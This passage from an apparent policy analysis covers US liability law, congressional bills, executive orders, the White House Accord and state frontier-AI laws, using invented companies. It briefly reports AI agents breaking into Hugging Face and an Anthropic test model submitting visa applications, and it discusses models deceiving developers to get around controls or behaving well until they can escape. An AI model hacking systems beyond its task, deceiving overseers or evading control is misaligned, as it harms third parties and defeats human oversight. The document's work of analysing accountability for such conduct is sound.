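In a negligence case, Marlpit might argue that Corvane should have cut its test computers off from the internet. Corvane might reply that nobody could have predicted the break-in. Herbosch notes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can't fully anticipate what autonomous systems will do. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that this unpredictability doesn't excuse known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly claim that an intrusion by its agents was unforeseeable.

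In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than the company's conduct. Many states require a plaintiff who alleges a bad design to show that a safer one was feasible, which usually takes expert witnesses. Marlpit could bring this claim if one of Corvane's customers had been running the agent, because a plaintiff does not need to have bought the product. The claim is poorly suited to an accident inside the laboratory. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

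Strict liability would help Marlpit most, because Corvane would have to pay however careful it had been. The law already treats people who keep wild animals or use dynamite this way. According to an essay in Noema, frontier AI development belongs in the same category because its consequences can also be abnormally dangerous. Courts usually consider whether an activity is uncommon as well as dangerous, so they may accept this argument more readily for training a frontier model, which few companies do, than for running an agent, which many businesses do.

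Marlpit could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As Dickinson Wright explains, the Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if someone intended the unauthorised access, and Corvane didn't know about the break-in. Treating the agent as Corvane's employee might not solve the problem. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and software has no legal duties to breach.

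Corvane can't avoid liability by blaming the agent, at least in California. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Corvane could still argue that it took reasonable care.

### Rulings and pending cases

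In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

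Also in May 2025, a state judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued for defamation because ChatGPT produced a false account of him embezzling money. The judge gave several reasons, including that there was no evidence OpenAI had been negligent, and pointed to its work on reducing errors and its warnings to users. The ruling shows the limits of suing for negligence, since a developer can follow good industry practice and still release a system that makes harmful mistakes.

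Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is unlikely to help Corvane. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) says the law is generally acknowledged not to cover generative AI, because an AI company's model helps produce the content. In any case, Marlpit's complaint is about a break-in, not anything the agent published.

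Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits that concern OpenAI's rogue agents more directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Both laws normally require private claimants to show that they suffered a loss themselves, which may be difficult for an advocacy group. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If the court agreed, OpenAI would need something close to a licence to develop new models, even though no legislature had voted to require one.

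A third case tests whether a developer must pay for its users' misconduct. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She has sued only the developer, not the users who asked for the images, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

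Liability works by making a precaution cheaper than the harm it prevents. Suppose that a precaution costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. A company that would have to pay for all of the harm saves

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

in expected damages. The precaution is worth five times its cost, so a company that cares only about profit will take it.

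Now suppose the company has only $1 billion. It would go bankrupt after the accident and its victims would lose the other $9 billion. The precaution now saves the company

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

which is half the cost. The company will skip the precaution, although the benefit to everyone together is still $100 million. In general, a precaution that costs C and lowers the probability by Δp pays for itself only if

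C < Δp × min(L, A)

where L is the harm and A is the most the company can pay. In this example, the company needs at least $2 billion in assets before the precaution makes financial sense.

A company can't pay more than it has, so harm beyond the value of its assets costs it nothing extra. A developer with $1 billion in assets therefore has no more financial reason to prevent an engineered pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage than to prevent a $1 billion accident. Liability is weakest against the catastrophes that most worry supporters of frontier regulation. It works much better for an intrusion like the one at Marlpit, because almost any developer could pay for the damage.

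Large companies have this problem too, but only with larger harms. Corvane takes in about $300 billion a year, so it could pay $10 billion out of less than two weeks' revenue, but it couldn't pay for the pandemic. It could also limit what it would have to pay by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets, because shareholders, including parent companies, normally don't have to pay a company's debts.

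Making it easier for victims to win doesn't solve this. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims wouldn't need to prove a defect, but they still couldn't collect $10 billion from a company with $1 billion. Strict liability could also discourage developers from building useful models, such as one that speeds up medical research, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

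### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed two remedies in 2024. One is to require developers to insure themselves against harm they couldn't pay for. If the company in the example had to carry $10 billion of coverage, an insurer would have to pay the other $9 billion of the loss. The insurer could therefore reduce the premium by up to $90 million if the company took the precaution. It would also have its own reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

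American nuclear power already works somewhat like this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large reactors buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, they must also contribute to a shared fund worth roughly $16 billion. But Congress capped the industry's liability at the sum of the two, so the public still bears much of the risk of the worst accidents.

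Insurance restores the incentive only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Car insurers can calculate premiums from millions of past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to use in the same way. An insurer that can't tell whether a precaution works will charge the same price with or without it. No insurer has enough assets to pay for a $10 trillion pandemic, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance companies are already wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for the American industry, gave them optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

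Requiring insurance would also make it harder for small companies to compete. Larkspur, the invented start-up that has taken in $30 million over three years, might not find insurance it could afford. Requiring more insurance for more dangerous models would reduce this problem, but someone would first have to measure how dangerous each model is.

Weil's other remedy is for harm that nobody can insure. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages (an amount beyond the victim's loss) to make the developer pay for the larger risk it took. Suppose such near misses are a hundred times as common as the $10 billion catastrophe. Charging $90 million for each would, on average, recover the $9 billion that the company couldn't pay after the catastrophe itself. If the $20 million precaution also prevented a hundred times as many near misses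 as catastrophes, it would prevent one near miss on average. That would save the company $90 million in punitive damages on top of the original $10 million, so the precaution would again be worth $100 million to it.

The calculation depends on how much more common near misses are than the catastrophe, which nobody knows. If they were ten times as common, the right charge would be $900 million, and if they were a thousand times as common, it would be $9 million. Judges and juries would have to guess, much as the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act would.

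American courts also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would probably need legislation. Even then, the Constitution might limit the awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely satisfy due process. If Marlpit's $4 million loss counted as a near miss, a $90 million award would be more than 22 times its compensation. A penalty paid to the government might face a different constitutional test, but officials would still have to guess the amount.

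Heavy damages would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which would undermine the reporting duty that Trahan wants to add to the FRONTIER Act. And some dangers may produce no near misses. If a model behaved well until it could escape control permanently, courts would have had no earlier accident to punish.

### The bills before Congress

Several recent proposals would make it easier to sue developers. They differ in who could bring a case and what the developer must have done wrong.

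| Proposal | Who could act | Against whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act, discussion draft of October 2026 | Third parties harmed by an AI agent | Developers | Harm caused by their agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026 | Prosecutors, the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and victims of hacking | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by agents, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
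| AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 | The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private claimants | Developers, and in some cases the businesses that use their systems | Defective design, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonable danger |

Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is meant to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring expects it to create a right to sue over hacking by AI agents. That right would matter most to a company like Marlpit, which has no contract with the developer and can't easily prove intent.

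Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Marlpit would no longer have to show that Corvane intended the break-in. Corvane could hardly claim ignorance, because frontier developers test their models for hacking ability. Skipping the tests wouldn't protect it if the ability was obvious anyway. The case would depend on whether Corvane's safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

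Operators, the people and businesses that run agents, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, in MeriTalk's wording. Recklessness normally means that a person consciously ignored a serious risk, and it is unclear how that applies to software. In a Washington Post article, Hawley instead described users who deploy their agents recklessly. A bill that applied the word to the user, as he did, would be easier for a court to apply.

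Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison. Unlike damages, the threat of prison doesn't weaken when the company runs out of money, so it could deter some risky conduct that civil liability can't. But a prosecutor would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and an administration that opposes new AI rules may not want to bring it. State attorneys general could sue to block hacking by AI agents without waiting for the Justice Department. Imprisoning someone for weak safeguards may also be unfair if they meant no harm, especially while experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

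Developers can try to pass the cost on to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Those terms can't stop Marlpit from suing the provider, because Marlpit never agreed to them, but the provider might use them to resist its customers' claims. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). By contrast, another Senate bill would give developers immunity from some claims over errors when professionals use their products at work, except in cases of fraud or knowing misrepresentation, according to its text on Congress.wiki.

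The AI LEAD Act would apply ordinary product liability law to AI systems across the country. A claimant could show that a reasonable alternative design existed or, in some cases, ask the court to infer a defect, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill also partly addresses developers that can't pay. A business that used the system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* (2025) explains. If the developer was bankrupt, the victim might still collect from that business, though few businesses could cover a $9 billion shortfall.

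## What the executive branch can do without Congress

The liability bills, like the FRONTIER Act, still need votes in both houses. A president can act sooner, because earlier Congresses passed laws giving the executive branch broad powers over defence supplies, foreign transactions, government purchasing and consumer protection. Those Congresses did not have AI developers in mind, so using the laws against a developer depends on how broadly officials, and later judges, will interpret them.

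Courts limit what a president can order. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed it. A president who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would likewise need a statute that allowed it.

### Demanding reports under the Defense Production Act

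The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets officials demand information about the country's industry. Biden used this second power in *Executive Order 14110* (2023, Federal Register) to require reports from AI developers. They had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of their safety tests. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

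Wilfully ignoring such a demand is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so this was formal regulation, but it only required developers to report information. A developer whose model did badly in a test had to report the result but could still release the model. Critics argued that Congress had meant the power for surveys of military suppliers, not for supervising commercial software. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had proposed, but not adopted, a rule to make the reports quarterly.

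A president could also try to apply priority orders to the computers developers use. If officials ordered a cloud company to run urgent government work on chips a developer had rented, the developer's training run would have to wait. The government used such orders in 2020 to get ventilators and vaccine supplies it needed, but an order whose real purpose was to keep chips away from a developer would be much easier to challenge.

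### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Biden used the act in the same 2023 order, telling the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He based this on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in 2015, according to his message to Congress, *House Document 118-75* (2023).

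The Act doesn't easily apply to an American company that trains a model in Tennessee and sells it to Americans, though an aggressive administration might cite the company's foreign investors to justify using it. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which could include published model weights. Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, so the Court may be unwilling to find other large powers in it. Export law has worked better so far, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed.

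### Government purchasing

The government can set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. He could also have required every seller to hire an outside safety auditor. But the conditions must relate to purchasing. Several appeals courts ruled against Biden's requirement that contractors' employees get vaccinated against Covid-19, because they saw it as public health policy. Developers can also avoid the conditions by not selling to the government.

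A developer will find it harder to decline if the government puts pressure on its other customers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, which prohibited defence contractors from using its technology, according to the military news site SOFX. A legal case over the designation was still before a court in Washington in June. Such a designation can cost a developer far more than its government contracts, because a large manufacturer with some defence work might find it simpler to stop using the product everywhere.

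The dispute shows that purchasing power can change a developer's behaviour without a new law. The department used it to make a developer loosen its restrictions, but a president who wanted stricter safeguards could use it to demand them, and the next president could reverse that.

### What CAISI can and cannot require

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, relies entirely on voluntary agreements with developers. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

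Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title. He made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Voluntary testing can find serious flaws. In 2025 CAISI staff found a way to take control of the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have good reason to cooperate when a flaw is easy to fix and would embarrass them later. But CAISI can't make a developer disclose that a new model exists, provide access to it, allow enough time for testing or withhold it after a bad result.

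### The June 2026 order on testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that arranges for the government to see some models before anyone else outside the companies that made them. According to SOFX, much of the urgency came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find critical software weaknesses.

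Trump had nearly signed a stronger version. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allows 30 days. SOFX reported that Trump worried about putting American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. A consultant cited by PPC Land attributed the delay to industry opposition, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

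Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to set up a process with these steps:

1. A developer may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development.
2. Officials use classified tests to measure its ability in cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
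4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the first outside partners, which may be well before the public can use the model. Officials could therefore warn a power company about a weakness while few people had the means to exploit it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days or none. If the tests went badly, officials could ask for a delay but could not impose one under this section, which expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The section does not affect other laws, and only ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence.

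The order also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could guide an amateur in making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are good. The order never mentions CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only an advisory role, through NIST. BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

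Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026), which is unsurprising because compliance was voluntary for them. Its binding instructions are to federal agencies, which had 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures are close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and they will be useful whether or not developers cooperate with the tests.

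### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page agreement that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made commitments to President Biden in 2023, did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

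1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or getting into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

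The law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison. By contrast, the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". It says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

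Even a company that kept the promise could take large risks, because nobody has to judge whether its limits are strict enough. The Accord's auditor assesses whether the controls work, as the compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act would. The reports go to the company's own board, which is a weak check at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

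The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Meetings between competitors can break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The administration could reduce this risk by sponsoring a voluntary agreement between the companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow the rules a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate.

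### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management.

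The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its report is due around 12 February 2027. The charter calls for an assessment of threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the effects of overregulation. Politico's copy of the charter, as relayed by N1 in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, allows Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to extend the Force or transfer its work to another agency.

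At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system through which developers can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. The Force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

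No federal reporting law backs that warning. The charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to report such incidents, according to the Hindustan Times. Recommending such a duty would be a significant change in the administration's position, but Congress would probably have to act on the recommendation.

Members of the Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates with them, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

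| Date | What the companies accepted |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The Accord also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the companies promised only to try to hold the board meeting.

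### The FTC investigation

Clayton says existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The FTC is now testing the claim about consumer protection law. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October a spokesperson confirmed that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

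The FTC used the subpoenas to request documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The source also said the commission planned to question top executives. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can go to court if a company refuses to hand over documents.

The commission can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A signatory that advertised its compliance with the Accord and then skipped the audit would risk a deception case. An unfairness case is harder because the commission would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A laboratory test that goes wrong and damages another company's systems is far from the usual unfairness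 case.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually gets an order that requires the company to change its conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order against OpenAI could require outside security assessments for 20 years, much longer than any executive order is likely to last. However, the commission had announced no violation when it confirmed the inquiry. Ferguson is now both its chairman and a vice chair of the president's task force, so the White House could easily ask for a quiet settlement if it wanted one.

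The Justice Department can prosecute crimes, and the June order told it to prioritize cases against people who use AI to hack. In November, the department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). The task force targets people who misuse AI, so it does little about a developer whose agents break into a system without being told to.

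### Whether self-policing works

The administration has a reasonable case for relying on the companies, and its strongest argument is speed. The signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing the Accord, while the FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after enactment. The companies also know their models best and can change a control as soon as it proves useless. Kupor argues that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing, though he also wants the government to verify companies' claims. "We're not just going to sit around," he said of waiting for their assurances, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

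Companies sometimes make commercial sacrifices that the law doesn't require. Keith reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns in the same week that the FTC confirmed its inquiry. It is hard to tell how much the company was motivated by conscience and how much by fear of another public accident.

Critics reply that companies are most likely to break a promise when keeping it would hurt their business. Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to the Hindustan Times. Clayton's own comparisons help her argument. He said the country had promoted aviation and safety together, and that the SEC had protected investors while helping companies raise money. Congress passed laws with mandatory rules in both cases. Pilots and aircraft have needed federal approval since the 1920s, and companies must follow the SEC's disclosure rules even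 when competitors are catching up.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight 2023 commitments to score the public disclosures of all 16 companies that eventually signed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

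These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would still get zero. The study shows that two years later the public often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their promises, which is a serious fault in an agreement that depends on public pressure.

Individual cases give the critics more support. The companies had promised to publish a report with each significant new model, yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible within a year, and people familiar with the team told reporters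 that it had never received anything close to that share. Publishing a report late saves a company some embarrassment or a few weeks. The promise that fared much worse involved computing power, which a company needs most to compete.

The Accord's cheaper parts will therefore probably survive. Hiring an auditor costs a company like Google almost nothing, and failing to hire one would be obvious. The harder test will come when an auditor or an internal team finds a fault that would take months to fix while a competitor is about to release a better model. Under the Accord, outsiders might never learn of the fault.

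The administration could learn much about which AI developers keep their word. It could use the Defense Production Act to demand the auditors' reports, as Biden used it to demand test results, and refuse to buy models from developers that would not publish a summary. The FTC could then compare the reports with what the companies told their customers. Developers could challenge the demand in court, and a later president could end the arrangement in a day.

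## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

The next president can cancel an executive order or let a voluntary agreement lapse, but a state law stays in force until the state legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it. State laws are also the only American statutes written for frontier developers.

States moved first partly because they can pass laws more easily. In California, Democrats hold the governorship and both houses of the legislature, so they can pass a bill without Republican votes, while a bill in Congress normally needs support from both parties. The first state laws also required little that the companies had not already promised. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had a group of experts report on frontier AI, and Senator Wiener built a second bill around disclosure. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill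 No. 53* (2025), the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was harsher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws, on the understanding that legislators would soften it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then passed SB 315 by 110 votes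 to 0 in its House and 52 to 5 in its Senate, MeriTalk reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

### How one state's law reaches the whole country

The Brussels effect, in which companies follow one market's rules everywhere, also works between American states. California's SB 53 requires Corvane, the invented retail and cloud computing group, to have and follow a plan for protecting its unreleased model weights, even if they are stored in Tennessee. Corvane must also publish the plan on its website, where people in any state can read it.

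Corvane could try to avoid a state's law by leaving the state. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state, and Illinois's has the same limit. But leaving would mean turning away every customer there, including national companies with offices in Manhattan or Chicago. Leaving California would be harder still for developers with their headquarters and much of their staff there.

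The Constitution limits a state's power to regulate businesses elsewhere, but perhaps not enough to help Corvane. States may not favour their own businesses over those of other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. The frontier laws don't favour local developers either. A free speech challenge might have a better chance. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech. A developer could argue that a compulsory report on catastrophic risk also forces it to express opinions.

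### What the three laws require

The California and New York columns of the table follow the statutory text, which for New York is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois column relies on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws use the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers. To count as a large frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

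| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety plan | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report with each new model | All frontier developers; risk assessments from large ones | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same |
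| Serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious risks | No special protection | Protection for staff who handle serious risks |
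| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

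A $1 million fine is tiny for a company of Corvane's size, which spends roughly that much on AI every 26 minutes. Larkspur, the invented start-up with $30 million in revenue over three years, must publish a short report with each model and disclose serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the difference between the 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines, which attracts the most attention. Under all three laws, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. If an intruder copied Corvane's best model, the company would have no duty to report it until someone was hurt or killed. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition.

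The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow the state definition is. It injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California only under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their honesty. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could dispute that for a long time.

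New York's law may become stricter without another vote by the legislature, because the new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's technology department can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. SB 53 protects whistleblowers more strongly than New York's law does. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

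Illinois adds the audit, which tests whether a developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience. The audit does not evaluate the quality of the safety plan, a task the FRONTIER Act gives to its licensed assessors.

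Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Both began in 2025 as attempts to build up the outside auditing industry. The first version of SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given developers of certified systems a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 originally proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. As introduced, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor.

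### Enforcement so far

Of the state laws, only SB 53 has been in effect long enough to be enforced. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety plan seemed to require for models with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the plan required the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI does not appear to have been fined.

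The dispute shows a strength and a weakness of a law that makes companies follow their own plans. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published its plan, but OpenAI also wrote the sentence whose meaning is in dispute.

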